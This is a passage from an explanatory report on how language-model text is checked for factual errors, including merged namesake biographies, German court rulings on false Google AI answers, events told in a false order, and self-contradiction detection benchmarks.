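Chiang and Lee also checked whether models write about the best-known person with a given name. When the passages covered several people with the same name and the paragraph described a single person, the model chose the person with the most Wikipedia page views in only 45% to 55% of cases. A user who asks about a famous person can't assume that the answer is about that person.

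### Where D-FActScore can go wrong

The method needs a source already sorted by person. Wikipedia gives each notable person a page, so the checker can be told to use only that page. Chiang and Lee describe what happens without such a source, using the example of a doctoral student who has no Wikipedia article. A search might find a LinkedIn profile and several pages of academic papers under the same name. Before checking any claims, the checker would have to do what the original model failed to do and work out which pages belong to the same student, perhaps by following links from the profile to a personal homepage.

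If the checker links a group of claims to the wrong person, it checks every claim in the group against the wrong source. Suppose a correct biography of Ruth Varga the executive has seven claims, but the checker's search has found only the novelist's page. The checker compares all seven claims with that page, and the biography scores 0/7. This risk was small in Chiang and Lee's test, because the program looked for candidates among the passages that the model had used to write the biography. It would be larger for a text whose sources are unknown.

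Mistakes in grouping can hide an error as well as create one. If the program put the claim about the novel in its own group, it would link that claim to the novelist and give the merged biography 100%. The method requires grouping claims by what a reader would believe, but a language model that has learned about both women in training might easily group them by what is true.

Like FActScore, D-FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so adding another man's criminal conviction to a doctor's profile lowers the score no more than a wrong graduation year does.

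Finally, Chiang and Lee tested only short biographies, although places, companies and ships share names too.

### Questions about an ambiguous name

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) covered that wider range in *AmbigDocs*. They also started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, but they asked questions instead of requesting biographies, and gave the models documents about the different things that share a name. The collection has 36,098 questions, averaging 2.9 correct answers each. One question is "When did Senator Grundy serve in the United States Senate?" Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930.

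Lee and colleagues sort the answers into five types. A complete answer gives every correct answer along with the person it belongs to, and a partial answer does this for only some of them. An ambiguous answer gives one without identifying the person, and a merged answer combines several into one. The last type is no answer. They consider merged answers the worst because these may mislead the user.

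When asked about Senator Grundy, GPT-4 named both senators with that surname and gave the right dates for each. Llama2-7b wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. A reader can see without any source that these dates are impossible for one person. A check for impossible dates would catch this merger but miss the one in the Hanley biography, which has no such dates.

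For each person, Lee and colleagues measure what share of the reference answer's words appear in the model's answer, and what share of the words that distinguish that person (here "Felix" or "Joseph R.") appear in it. They multiply the two shares and average the products across people. Llama2-7b gave all the dates but neither man's first name, so it scores (1 × 0 + 1 × 0) / 2 = 0. Mistral-7b gave only Felix Grundy's name and dates, so it scores (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) / 2 = 0.5. GPT-4 scores 1.

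Across the whole test, no model averaged 0.5, even when it received only documents that contained the answers. GPT-4 scored 0.473, Mistral-7b 0.465 and GPT-3.5 0.234. The models had trouble keeping several namesakes apart in one answer. They could read the documents well enough, since all of them scored between 0.70 and 0.80 when given one document about one person. They also drew mostly on the documents, which supplied on average at least 84% of the words in their answers.

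Lee and colleagues got better results from worked examples than Chiang and Lee did. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58% of the questions, up about 20 points, and Mistral-7b to 43%, up about 10. This may be because the examples in *AmbigDocs* showed an answer that named each person, while Chiang and Lee's showed an answer about only one person. Llama2-7b's score fell with the examples, though, from 0.372 to 0.291.

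All of these models are from 2023, and systems in use in 2026 are far more capable. ChatGPT tended to write separate biographies, which suggests that better models make the error less often. But both tests were easier than a web search in one respect, because Wikipedia had already sorted its pages by person and labelled them.

### Separating namesakes before writing

The single-document results in *AmbigDocs* suggest a remedy. If models answer well when every passage is about the same person, a system could sort the retrieved passages by person and write a separate answer from each group. D-FActScore uses this grouping step to measure the error, and doing it before writing can also prevent the error. The single-document scores probably overstate the benefit, because the passages in that test were already perfectly sorted and the model had only one person to cover.

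After sorting, a system must still choose which answer to show. It can describe everyone with that name, as Lee and colleagues prefer, or ask the user which person they mean. Lee and colleagues accept that if one person is far better known than the others, answering about that person may be more useful than refusing. The answer should still make clear whom it describes. If a biography opens with "the swimmer", a reader looking for the coach will at least know that something is wrong.

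Search results cause problems even before the sorting. When Lee and colleagues let a search program choose the five documents, an average of only 1.2 were known to contain an answer, and GPT-4's score fell from 0.473 to 0.265. Sorting can only keep facts about one namesake out of another's biography, so it can't restore a person whose page the search never found.

### Merged identities in court

German courts began to deal with this kind of error in 2026. On 24 September, the Regional Court of Aachen ordered Google to stop showing three versions of a text about a doctor. Google's AI Mode, which uses a language model to answer searches, had written all three. The doctor had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until the end of June.

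*Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who learned from a colleague in late August what came up in a search for his name and the German word for suspension from duty. Google's AI answer said he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his post, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and accepted a six-figure settlement. None of this was true of him. The system had apparently attached his name to events involving another former senior employee of the same hospital.

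Schebitz reports that the newspaper articles Google linked as sources did not mention the doctor's name. The articles therefore can't have misled the system through a shared name, unlike in Dick Hanley's case, where each claim was true of one of two men with the same name. Here the two men had a hospital and a senior position in common, and the system presumably filled in the name from elsewhere. A strict checker could have caught the error by checking each claim separately, because no linked article supports the claim that a doctor of that name received a suspended sentence. A lenient checker might have accepted the claim because the hospital, the position and the suspended sentence matched. Sorting the passages by name would not have worked, so a system also has to check that a passage is about the person in the question.

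*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. The doctor wrote to Google on the day he learned of the text, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September had no effect either. The court treated the sentences as statements of fact, since a court can establish whether somebody has been convicted. It accepted the doctor's sworn statement that they were false, and it already knew that the criminal case concerned another man. It held Google responsible as a *Störer*, somebody who must stop an infringement that they have caused or knowingly contributed to, whether or not they are at fault. The court said that Google could easily have found that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

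That last point is a prediction about a language model, and the court seems to have been more confident in it than the experiments justify. However, an objection does give the model information the search lacked, namely that there are two men and which one the user means.

The order is interim. According to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, the court issued it without hearing Google first. Under German procedure, Google can object and obtain a hearing.

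The Aachen court relied on a judgment of 28 May 2026 by the Regional Court of Munich I. Two Munich publishers had sued because an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, linked them to fraud and subscription traps. According to *Landgericht*, a dpa news agency report in the Rhein-Zeitung, the system mixed information about the publishers with information about other firms that really were dubious, and invented connections that were not in the linked sources.

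Google argued that users could follow the links and check for themselves. The court rejected this, holding that the overview was a complete statement in itself and Google's own, and that Google was directly liable for it. According to an English translation of the judgment published by PPC Land (2026), some later overviews on the same subject warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a "dubious" firm, so Google's system could tell the two apart at least some of the time.

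The Munich and Aachen courts classified the false text differently. According to Haufe's *Google ist für KI-generierte Texte unmittelbar verantwortlich*, the Munich court regarded the overview mainly as an opinion that the publishers should not be recommended, even though they could show that they had never used subscription traps. Merging two firms can therefore produce an unfavorable opinion as well as a false fact, and an extractor that keeps only verifiable claims might drop the opinion.

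The Munich judgment was not final when it became public in June. Foo (2026), in *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, quotes Google as planning to appeal and calling the errors "specific and narrow". Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, relays another outlet's report that a settlement followed. If so, a higher court will presumably not review the ruling.

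In early June the Regional Court of Berlin II had issued a decision that conflicts with the other two on who is responsible for an AI answer. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that the Berlin court treated AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited responsibility as an indirect contributor. The dispute was about trademarks and AI answers that mentioned imitation perfumes, and kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* summarises the outcome as no trademark infringement and no claim under unfair competition law. Because the case did not involve mistaken identity, it leaves open how the court would treat a merged biography.

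These cases show that a widely used search engine was still attaching one person's history to another in August 2026. They can't show how often this happens, because they include only people who found the error, complained and went to court. The doctor in Aachen found out because a colleague happened to search for his name.

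## True events in a false order or with a false cause

A text about one person can mislead readers by putting true events in the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with three sentences. The true version is "Mike hit Amy. Mike and Amy broke up. Amy went to movies with John." If the last sentence moves to the front, many readers will think Mike hit Amy because she went out with another man, which shifts some of the blame onto her. Both versions make the same three claims, so claim-by-claim checking gives them the same score.

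### The order of telling, the order of events and the cause

Whether a text like this misleads depends on the order in which it tells the events, the order in which readers will believe they happened, and the causes it suggests. These are often linked, but not always.

In an invented history of Tarn Meters, the sentence "Varga became chief executive in 2015, a year after Tarn had lost its largest customer" mentions the later event first but makes the order clear. "Tarn lost its largest customer, so the owners made Varga chief executive" gives the events in the right order but may give a false cause, because the previous chief executive might have retired on a date he had chosen years before.

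A checker that compared the order of the sentences with the order of the events would reject harmless flashbacks. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two orders and gives a real example of a false order of events. According to one account of Donald Trump's first impeachment, the congressman Adam Schiff described Trump's call with the Ukrainian president before the White House released its memorandum of the call. Both events happened, but the White House released the memorandum a day before Schiff spoke. The false order makes it look as though Schiff could not have read the memorandum before he spoke.

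A cause can't come after its effect. If Tarn lost its customer before Varga took over, she can't have driven it away as chief executive. But one event coming before another doesn't prove that it caused the other. "Because Varga closed Tarn's older factory, sales rose" may be false even if the factory closed first and sales did rise.

Chiang and Lee give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both halves are true, but the second doesn't cause the first. There is no order to check, because neither a city's population nor a mountain's height is an event. Anyone reading the sentence would reject it, but a checker that splits it into two claims and drops the "because" would pass it. Chiang and Lee's score groups claims by person and doesn't address false causes, which they left to later work.

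### MontageLie

Zheng and colleagues built MontageLie to test whether checkers notice when true events are put in a false order. It is named after the film technique of giving real scenes a new meaning by rearranging them. The test has 1,303 instances, each built from a long source and a correct summary of it. Of these, 637 come from a collection of book summaries and 666 from recaps of television episodes. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from 2024, to write false versions of each correct summary.

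1. Extract the events. The model broke the correct summary into a list of independent events in chronological order.
2. Shuffle them. A program rearranged the list four times, with a different amount of disorder each time.
3. Rewrite. The model wrote a new summary from each shuffled list, one event at a time. At each step, the prompt told it that the new event happened after everything already in the text, and asked it to continue naturally. The researchers did it this way because the model often failed to keep the shuffled order when it received the whole list at once.
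4. Paraphrase. The model retold the correct summary and the four false ones with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback, while keeping the meaning.

Each instance therefore has ten summaries, two true and eight false. Because of the paraphrasing, some true summaries tell events out of order without misrepresenting when they happened, so a checker can't succeed just by comparing sentence order with the source.

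The researchers measure disorder with a quantity called ShuffleD. Take every pair of events in the shuffled list and count the pairs in which the later event comes first. If there are *n* events and Inv is the number of reversed pairs, then

ShuffleD = Inv / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2).

The denominator is the total number of pairs, so the result ranges from 0 for the true order to 1 for a complete reversal. The shuffled story about Amy puts the evening with John before the blow and the break-up, when it should come after both. This reverses two of the three pairs, so ShuffleD is 2/3.

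The four difficulty levels are ranges of ShuffleD: 0.80 to 0.90 for easy, 0.55 to 0.65 for medium, 0.30 to 0.40 for hard and 0.05 to 0.15 for extreme hard. The easy level has the most disorder because a nearly reversed story should be the easiest to notice. A story of five events has ten pairs, so an extreme-hard lie swaps two neighbouring events and leaves the rest in place.

Two people compared a sample of 200 false summaries with the originals. They judged that the meaning had changed in 100% of the easy ones and 96% of the extreme-hard ones, and that the events themselves were intact in 98% to 100% at every difficulty level. So in their view, even a small swap usually changed the meaning. However, they didn't judge whether a reader would come away with a false idea of why something happened, which is a stricter test.

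### How checkers performed

Zheng and colleagues scored each method by AUC-ROC, where random guessing scores 50%. The table gives the scores, in percent, for the hardest level and the average over all four levels.

| Method | How it works | Extreme hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Checks each claim | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Checks each sentence | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Judges the whole text | 59.24 | 63.49 |
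| GPT-4o-mini | Judges the whole text | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | Checks claims and the order of events | 57.87 | 65.25 |

As expected, FActScore does no better than guessing. AlignScore does slightly better, and Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because it works with whole sentences, which keep a little more context than single claims.

Part of AlignScore's lead may come from differences in wording, not order, though. ROUGE-1, an old measure that counts the words two texts share and ignores their order, averaged 53.96%. Shuffling events can't change that count, so the true and false summaries must also differ slightly in wording. This is plausible because people wrote the original summaries and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the false ones. A method that scores a few points above 50% may be detecting that difference.

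GPT-4o-mini, which read the source and the summary together and gave a single score, had the best average AUC-ROC of any existing method, at 64.23%. A judge would do about as well if it gave every true summary 4 out of 5, gave 30% of the false summaries a lower score, and gave the other false summaries 4. It would rank a true summary above a false one 30% of the time and tie the other 70%, and ties count as half, so its AUC-ROC would be 30% + 70%/2 = 65%.

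The prompt may have limited the judges' performance. Zheng and colleagues adapted it from an existing template for rating consistency. It doesn't mention the order of events, so a judge that interprets consistency as agreement on facts could reasonably give a shuffled summary a high score. It also allows only scores from 1 to 5, which produces many ties. The results therefore show how well these models detect a false order without being told to look for one, and the models may do better when told.

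In the Qwen-3 family, the average score also rose steadily with model size, from 50.90% for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to 63.49% for the one with 32 billion. Stronger models would therefore probably score higher.

Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini gave similar scores to the original summaries and their paraphrases, and they took this as a sign that it handles rephrasing well. But a judge that is barely sensitive to order will also accept a flashback, so this result is little evidence of whether the model can tell a flashback from a false order.

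### Adding order to the score

Zheng and colleagues proposed DoveScore (Descriptive and Ordered-Event Verification Score) as a remedy. It keeps the basic design of claim-by-claim checking but treats events separately.

1. Split the text into descriptive facts ("Amy is a beautiful girl") and event facts ("Mike hit Amy").
2. Check each fact against the source.
3. Compare the sequence of the events with the source, and give an order score of 1 minus ShuffleD.
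4. Combine the results into a weighted precision, in which the order score reduces the credit for the events.

Suppose the text has *n*d descriptive facts, of which the source supports *s*d, and *n*e event facts, of which it supports *s*e. With *O* as the order score, the calculation is in effect

DoveScore = (*s*d + *O* × *s*e) / (*n*d + *n*e).

If the shuffled story about Amy also mentions that she is beautiful, it has one descriptive fact and three events, all true. The order score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so the story scores (1 + 1/3 × 3) / 4 = 0.5, while FActScore would give it 1.

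The penalty is much smaller when only a few events are out of order. Suppose Tarn's largest customer left in 2014 and two senior engineers resigned because of it. Varga then became chief executive, closed a factory and left to teach. A text that swaps the first two events reverses cause and effect, suggesting that the customer left because the engineers had gone. Only one of the ten pairs of events is in the wrong order, so the order score is 0.9. If the text also contains five true descriptive facts, it scores (5 + 0.9 × 5) / 10 = 0.95. If it had instead put the events in order but got the factory's colour wrong, it would have scored 0.9. DoveScore therefore deducts half as much for reversing cause and effect as for getting the colour wrong.

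The gap widens as the text gets longer. In a text with 30 events and no descriptive facts, one false claim lowers the score by 1/30, or about 0.033. Swapping two neighbouring events lowers it by 1/435, or about 0.002, because the swap changes the order of only one of the 435 pairs of events.

If the checker never made mistakes, even a small penalty would rank the true text above the false one. But if it wrongly rejects one true fact in a correct ten-fact summary, that summary drops to 0.9, below the 0.95 of the text with the swap. This may be why DoveScore falls behind both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3-32B at the extreme-hard level. Its overall average of 65.25% is 8.62 points above AlignScore's and 1.02 points above that of GPT-4o-mini as a whole-text judge. Its overall lead over the judges comes from the three easier levels, where it averages about 67.7% and GPT-4o-mini about 66.1%.

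DoveScore checks the order of events but not their causes, so it can't catch a false cause when the order is right. The sentence about Mount Fuji contains two true descriptive facts and no events, so it scores 1. A text that puts Varga's appointment after the loss of the customer but gives the wrong reason for the appointment also scores 1 if the checker looks only at the events and their order.

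A metric could weight each pair of events by how much its order matters, so that it penalizes swapping a cause with its effect more than swapping two unrelated events. Someone would then have to decide which events are connected, a judgement DoveScore avoids by treating every pair alike.

### What MontageLie leaves open

MontageLie labels every shuffled summary as false, but some shuffles may do little harm. A television recap often follows several plots at once. If a character in one plot buys a car before a character in another loses a job, reversing the two events changes their order but not their causes. A judge could arguably be right to give such a summary a high score, but the benchmark counts this as a mistake. The problem probably matters most at the extreme-hard level, where only a few pairs are reversed and those may be unimportant.

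The labels also depend on GPT-4o-mini first putting the events in the correct chronological order. If a summary contains a flashback, GPT-4o-mini might list the events in the wrong order, and shuffling that list could restore part of the true order. The human check makes it unlikely that this happened often.

The results are also limited to English summaries of novels and television episodes. A program created the false summaries on purpose, so they don't show what kinds of order errors models make unprompted, or how often. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available.

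Wang and colleagues extended this kind of test to news. Their benchmark, ChronoFake, has 30,706 articles built from real, dated events in Wikipedia. Some articles give the events a false order. Others are true, and tell the events either in sequence or with flashbacks. Because all the events are real, a detector can't succeed by finding a made-up one, and the flashbacks prevent it from relying on sentence order.

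They also built a detector called DelSA. A language model lists the events in an article and, separately, uses dates and words such as "earlier" and "after" to work out the order in which the article places them. The system then collects evidence for each event, builds a second timeline from that evidence, and compares the two timelines.

It can be hard to collect the right evidence. If a politician has given several speeches on a subject, a search for one may return a page about another from the wrong year. The page will seem to support the claim, so the checker will pass it. (Merged biographies cause a similar problem, but there the wrong evidence comes from another person's life.) The system needs a rough date for the event to pick the right page, but it needs the right page to find the date. During training, DelSA builds a provisional timeline, uses it to choose better evidence, and repeats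 the process. Wang and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods on ChronoFake and remains competitive on two existing collections of fake news. However, they designed both the test and the detector, and they constructed the false articles deliberately.

There is less evidence about errors of order in ordinary model output. *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of consistency errors in long stories written by language models, has a category for timelines and plot. It instructs its automatic judge to look for dates that clash, impossible durations, events that can't have happened at the same time, and effects without causes. Its example is a scorching July afternoon that turns to heavy snow three paragraphs later. An invented story has no outside record to check, so the judge can find only errors that make the story inconsistent. It would pass the shuffled story about Amy because nothing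 in that story is impossible.

### Can models put events in order?

A model that writes or checks a history has to get the order of events right. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested this by asking models to sort events they already knew from training. As the lists got longer, models got the whole order right much less often, but their answers still correlated strongly with the true order because they usually misplaced only a few events. In MontageLie's terms, these mistakes have a low ShuffleD, so they resemble the lies that were hardest to detect.

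GPT-5 sorted lists of every length without a mistake at medium or high reasoning effort, but at low or minimal effort it did worse on longer lists, as earlier models had.

Two studies appear to disagree about why models get the order of events wrong. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, conclude that models know the individual facts but fail to combine them. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, conclude that the errors come mostly from misreading how pairs of events are related, and seldom from failing to combine facts.

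Yu and colleagues tested small open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on questions about historical events that they had to answer from memory. One question asks the model to put the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War in order. A question counted only if the model had already given every fact it needed correctly, across several wordings, and had answered each part of the question separately. Simple ignorance therefore could not explain a wrong answer to the full question.

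Three of the models gave stable, correct answers to between 87.7% and 89.9% of the prompts that tested individual facts, but they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that compared two events. Every model with enough data failed at least 75% of the questions that needed eight facts.

The researchers also sorted 251 failures from two other sets of shorter questions by type. They attributed 70 to formatting or scoring and considered the other 181 genuine. Of those 181, 88 (49%) involved putting events in the wrong order or misjudging where a period began or ended.

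That figure is probably too high, because some of the questions are faulty. One example from this group asks which event happened between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb. The expected answer is the French Revolution, which came before both. Another asks whether the California Gold Rush or the Louisiana Purchase happened before the Panama Canal. The only accepted answer is the Gold Rush, although both came before the canal. A separate check found that the automatic grader also rejected many answers that a human considered correct.

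Sakhawat and colleagues gave models the story instead of relying on memory. They wrote 360 short narratives, mostly personal stories set in Bangladesh, and labelled the relationship between every pair of events. They used James Allen's 1983 system, which has 13 possible relations between two periods of time. One period may come before another, meet it, overlap with it, start it, finish it or fall during it. Each of these six has a converse, such as "after" for "before", and the thirteenth relation is "equal".

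Only 22 of the stories mention a year or a day of the month. In the rest, the reader has to work out the order of events from the narration. A story might describe a job interview and mention much later that the application had been shortlisted before it.

Five recent models received each story with a list of its events, and had to fill in a grid showing how every pair was related in time. The best, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was right in 75.3% of the cells it filled in, and GPT-6-Luna in 72.8%. Always answering "before" would have been right in about 60% of the same cells. Both models almost never recognised that two events partly overlapped. The measures used in MontageLie can't represent partial overlap, because they treat a story as a list in which each event comes either before or after every other.

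Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether the models were failing to combine relations by counting the errors a model could have avoided by using its own correct answers. For example, a model might correctly place A before B and B before C, but then place A after C. Among events at least two sentences apart, these made up only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors and at most 2.8% of any other model's. In the other cases, at least one of the relations the model needed was also wrong or missing. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is identifying the relations in the text.

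The low percentages understate how often models fail to combine relations, for two reasons. First, the researchers counted blank cells as errors. A row with one symbol too many or too few was unusable, so a model could lose all the relations in that row at once. DeepSeek had usable answers in only 60% of cells, so blanks made up nearly three-quarters of its errors. Second, a blank row removes most of the correct answers that the model could have combined. But even if all of DeepSeek's combining errors were in the cells it did fill in, they would account for only about a sixth of its wrong answers there (assuming that distant pairs resemble the rest), so misreading would still be the larger problem.

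The second reason is that a model might interpret each sentence correctly and still put one event in the wrong place on its timeline. Every relation involving that event could then be wrong, including the ones needed to correct the mistake. The test would count these errors as misreading. This possibility fits the study's finding that errors tend to cluster around the same events.

The researchers have not measured how often annotators agree across the collection, and 32 of their 360 labelled grids contain contradictory labels.

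### Why the two studies differ

The difference between the tasks explains most of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues excluded every question for which the model lacked a fact, so the remaining failures were almost certainly failures to combine facts. Sakhawat and colleagues had no such filter, so their models had to find the relations in a story before combining them, and a mistake in finding them affected everything after it.

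A model can easily compare "1876" and "1903" once it has both, but the order of an interview and a shortlisting may depend on the tense of a verb. DeepSeek was correct about 91% to 92% of the time when the narration, the event list, or both gave the events in their true order, but only 74% of the time when both put the later event first. So flashbacks can still mislead a strong model, especially if nothing else in the prompt suggests the right order.

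Finally, Yu and colleagues tested smaller models with extended reasoning turned off. When they turned it on for one of them, Qwen3-8B, the model correctly answered 70% to 75% of the questions it had previously failed. Its failure rate on questions about ranking events fell from between 83% and 100%, depending on the length of the list, to 4%. It still failed 53% of the questions that asked which events came after a given one. Sakhawat and colleagues set the reasoning effort to medium for every model that allowed it, so their test may not have produced some of the failures that Yu and colleagues found.

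These results suggest that a model that reasons before it answers should be fairly reliable at comparing known dates, but that working out the order of events a text describes is harder, particularly when the text has few dates and tells events out of sequence. A checker like DoveScore or DelSA needs to do both, so it will probably be more reliable on a company history full of dates than on the plot of a novel. Neither study tested whether a model can tell that one event caused another.

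## Statements in one text that contradict each other

A text contradicts itself when it makes two or more statements that can't all be true. For example, a company history might say in one place that Varga left the firm in 2017 and in another that she left in 2019. These statements contradict each other only if they refer to the same Varga and the same firm, and if she left only once. Readers assume conditions like these without noticing. Disagreements about whether two sentences contradict each other are often about whether such conditions hold.

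Two statements that contradict each other can both be false. If Varga left in 2018, a text that says 2017 in one place and 2019 in another is wrong in both. A statement and its exact denial can't both be false, since either Varga left in 2017 or Varga did not. When a text gives conflicting dates, numbers or names, usually all of them could be wrong.

### Three statements that clash although no two do

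Suppose the history of Tarn also says this about three of its staff:

> Varga joined before Brandt. Brandt joined before Lindqvist. Lindqvist joined before Varga.

A text might say that Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carla, and Carla is older than Anna. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't, so a checker that compares statements two at a time will miss the contradiction. The same pattern can involve any larger number of people. With ten people, the ten statements contradict one another, but any nine of them are compatible, so no fixed group size is enough to catch every contradiction.

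In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) use the term "conditional contradiction" for a clash between three documents in which two compatible statements, *p* and *q*, become mutually exclusive given a third, *r*. They write this as *r* implies *p* ⊕ *q*, where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. This is stricter than necessary, because *r* only has to rule out *p* and *q* both being true and can allow both to be false.

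In the main example, the Smith family always takes a tropical holiday in winter, enjoys skiing every winter, and takes only one holiday a year, always in winter. Any two of these claims are compatible. All three contradict each other only if the reader assumes that skiing requires a holiday, since the Smiths might live near a ski slope.

Such contradictions seem to be hard for people to find. Two expert annotators read 140 samples that were all supposed to contain a contradiction. They found one in 84 of the 100 samples meant to have a contradiction within one document or between two, but in only 17 of the 40 conditional samples. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that their contradictions are subtle, but some of the 40 may contain none. A language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote them, and in one published example the two documents that should exclude each other are identical. The researchers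 reread the 16 simpler samples that the annotators had missed and judged them contradictory, but they report no such check of the 23 missed conditional samples.

### Contradictions that disappear on a closer look

Many pairs of sentences look contradictory only because a condition is missing.

- **Dates.** "Tarn had 300 employees" and "Tarn had 220 employees" are both true if the firm shrank between 2014 and 2017.
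- **Senses.** "Sales rose" and "Sales fell" are both true if Tarn sold more meters at lower prices.
- **Speakers.** A text may quote an engineer who says that the owners pushed Varga out, and an owner who says that they begged her to stay. One of the two is wrong about Varga, but the text states only what each of them said.

Programs that detect contradictions can also raise false alarms about rules and procedures. Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, planted contradictions in 50 synthetic legal documents about an invented aerospace company. One document says that summaries go to the opposing party's lawyers automatically upon submission, and also that senior staff must approve the summaries before submission. The detection program reported this as a contradiction, but human annotators disagreed, presumably because the approval comes before submission and the distribution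 after.

Test designers differ on what counts as a contradiction. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023), a test described below, lists eight types of self-contradiction, including clashes of emotion, opinion and cause. Its example of a clash of cause is "I slam the door" followed by "After I do that, the door opens", but a slammed door can bounce open. In its example of a clash of opinion, a doctor calls a project a breakthrough and also dislikes it, but the doctor could be praising it out of politeness. The test therefore counts statements that fit together badly as well as statements that can't both be true, so a reader who marked only the second kind would lose points.

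### What a contradiction proves

At least one of the statements in a real contradiction must be false, so the contradiction sets an upper limit on the text's factual precision even before anyone checks a source. If a text of 30 claims gives two different years for Varga's departure, at most 29 of the claims can be true. If it gives three, at most 28 can.

Determining which statement is false requires evidence. When the contradiction comes from treating two people as one, as with the two Senators Grundy, each statement may be true of one of them.

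Consistency is only weak evidence that a text is accurate. A novelist could write 60 claims about Tarn Meters that are all invented but don't contradict each other. A model that gets Varga's leaving date wrong and repeats the error throughout also produces a consistent text.

### The cost of comparing everything

Checking every pair of claims in a 60-claim text for contradictions takes 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 comparisons. Checking every group of three takes 60 × 59 × 58 / 6 = 34,220, and every group of four takes 487,635. At one comparison per second, the pairs take about half an hour, the groups of three nine and a half hours, and the groups of four more than five days. Running the comparisons in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computing. Gokul and colleagues consider even the 190 pairs among 20 retrieved documents too many for a system that has to answer a user promptly.

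If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of harmless groups, it would raise about 18 false alarms from the pairs and about 342 from the triples.

The simplest way to reduce the number of pairs to check is to compare only claims about the same subject. If the 60 claims fall into six groups of ten, there are 6 × 45 = 270 pairs. But a program that files claims by person would put "Varga ran Tarn alone throughout 2016" under Varga and "Brandt was Tarn's joint chief executive from 2015 to 2018" under Brandt, and would never compare them. Filing each claim under every name it mentions would put both under Tarn. But nearly every claim in a history of Tarn mentions the firm, so most of the reduction would be lost.

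Another way is to search the text for likely conflicts, as Mantravadi and colleagues do.

1. A program represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, and finds up to five sentences with the most similar lists. For 60 sentences this leaves at most 300 pairs.
2. A small model labels each pair. Its training was in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs that it calls contradictory go to the next step, as do pairs about which its confidence is 0.7 or lower.
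3. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, decides whether both sentences could be true and gives its confidence.
4. A formula weights the two verdicts by confidence and reports a contradiction if the result is above 0.5.

The formula keeps the two models' verdict when they agree and uses the more confident model's verdict when they disagree. Suppose the small model reports a contradiction with confidence 0.6, and GPT-4o finds none with confidence 0.9. The result is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4, so the program reports nothing.

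This search can miss a contradiction if the two sentences use such different words that neither is among the other's five nearest. It can also miss one if the small model confidently labels the sentences unrelated, because GPT-4o then doesn't check them. The program skips sentences of fewer than ten words, so it would discard every sentence in the original text about Varga. And since it compares only two sentences at a time, it can't find the contradiction among the three joining dates, which appears only when all three are read together.

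Mantravadi and colleagues tested each part on 100 pairs of sentences, each pair taken from a single document. The published percentages imply that 38 of the pairs were real contradictions and 62 were harmless.

| Detector | Contradictions found (of 38) | Harmless pairs flagged (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Small inference model | 31 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 10 |
| Both combined | 34 | 4 |

One of the contradictions the combined method missed looks easy to detect. A document says that all joint projects started after April 10, 2024 will follow a certain framework, and also that they are all exempt from it.

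The count of misses is probably too low, because the test includes only the pairs that the three detectors proposed and the contradictions that the researchers planted. It leaves out any accidental contradiction that no detector proposed.

The remaining shortcut is to give a language model the whole text and ask whether the text contradicts itself. This avoids listing pairs of statements, and the model could in principle detect a contradiction among any number of statements. Whether it does so in practice has to be tested by experiment.

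### How well models find contradictions in a whole text

In early experiments from 2023, Mündler and colleagues looked for contradictions in text written by language models. They had a model write two sentences for the same context, used a language model to detect conflicts between them, and then revised the text to remove the conflicts. By this measure, 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences were self-contradictory. A finished answer would contain fewer visible contradictions, because it includes only one of the two sentences. The figure is closer to a measure of how often the model would contradict a sentence if asked to write it again.

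Li and colleagues tested how well models notice contradictions in a document they read. They used news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories of up to about 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4 picked statements in each document and wrote sentences that contradicted them. A program then added a contradictory sentence to the document or replaced the original statement with it, rejecting edits that made the text read badly. Two annotators checked each document with the contradictory sentences highlighted. The final set had 449 documents with one planted contradiction and 442 without.

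When asked only to answer yes or no to whether a document contradicted itself, the models did little better than guessing, with accuracy between 50.1% and 53.8%. GPT-4 answered yes for just 8% of the contradictory documents, and GPT-3.5 for 0.2%, which is one document. But when the prompt stated that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five likeliest sentences, GPT-4 included the planted one 70.2% of the time, compared with 16% for random choice. GPT-4 could therefore often find a contradiction when told there was one, but it rarely reported one otherwise.

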